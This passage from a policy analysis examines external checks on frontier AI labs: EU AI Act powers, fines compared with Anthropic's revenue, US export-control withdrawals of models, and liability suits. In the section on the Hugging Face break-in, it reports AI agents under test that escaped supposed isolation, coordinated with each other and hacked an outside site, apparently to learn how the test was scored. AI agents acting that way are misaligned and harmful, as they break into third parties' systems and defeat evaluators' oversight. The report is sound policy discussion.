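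The European Commission can demand documents from a company, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It therefore doesn't have to accept the company's judgment. The company can't choose the examiner or end the examiner's access. But this check depends on the Commission's AI Office having enough skilled staff to challenge a long technical argument from a company that knows its model better.

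### Fines compared with revenue

The maximum penalties look very different when compared with a frontier lab's income. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion was about $184 million a day. The EU figure below assumes a full year at that rate.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
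| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | 11 days |

In the earlier illustration, a delayed launch cost Anthropic about $600 million a week. The largest EU fine would equal this many weeks of delay:

$2.0 billion ÷ $0.6 billion ≈ 3.3 weeks

A lab that cared only about money would pay that fine rather than wait a month, even if it were certain to be caught. California could find many violations in one case, but the fines for a hundred would still cost Anthropic only about half a day's revenue.

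A fine can hurt a company by more than these amounts, because customers and recruits may avoid it once a regulator has publicly found that it broke its safety rules. Anthropic also has public shareholders now, who can sue if it misleads them about something important and the share price falls when the truth comes out. A 5 percent fall from the offer valuation would wipe out $75 billion in market value, so a lawyer at the company would probably worry more about a false statement to investors than about SB 53. The threat of a lawsuit helps only if somebody discovers the false statement, which again depends on outsiders with good access.

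### Federal access and export controls

The US government has used much stronger powers with much less explanation. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company had put Claude Fable 5 on general sale three days earlier. It restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

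These 19 days are the clearest example of an outsider stopping a frontier lab from selling a finished model. The public paid for the check, and Anthropic had no say in who carried it out.

But nobody outside the government can judge whether it was right. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The government may have had a good security reason to act in June, but without published criteria, a lab can't prepare for the test and the public can't tell a safety decision from a political one. A government with this much discretion could also let a dangerous model through because it liked the company.

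### The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents that it believed were isolated. The agents communicated with each other and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed testing incidents of their own, though Amodei considers the incidents elsewhere in the industry less severe.

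The break-in happened during testing, before OpenAI had a release to approve. A framework that applies only at launch would not have covered it, which is a strong reason for outsiders to look at training and internal use as well.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state already had some influence over the company through the conditions its attorney general set for the 2025 restructuring. Unlike those conditions, a lawsuit allows a court to compel OpenAI to hand over internal documents and make its executives testify under oath.

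Those documents could be important. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the warnings described this kind of failure, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The company may reply that its staff raise many concerns and that it can't act on all of them. These are still allegations, and the case may take years.

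A lawsuit of this kind could also affect how labs write their frameworks. To decide what a careful company would have done, a court may look at the precautions the lab itself thought necessary. A lab that breaks a precise promise therefore gives its opponents much more useful evidence than a lab that promised only to "strive". Lawmakers could remove this advantage of vague wording by setting minimum precautions for every lab.

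Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. The Hugging Face incident caused little damage, so compensation alone would hardly affect OpenAI, although penalties or a court order to change its testing might. In a disaster the problem is reversed. Suppose that a group of agents caused $300 billion of damage, which is within the range that Amodei fears. OpenAI's annualised revenue in July was somewhere between $32 billion and $54 billion, so the damages would equal this many years of it:

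$300 billion ÷ $54 billion ≈ 6 years

$300 billion ÷ $32 billion ≈ 9 years

If OpenAI caused a disaster with trillions of dollars in damage, it would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid for all of it. Its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no more reason to prevent a $3 trillion disaster than a $1.5 trillion one. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large losses, because an insurer would want to inspect the lab's safeguards before setting a price. For the largest losses, only a check that operates before the damage occurs can protect the public.
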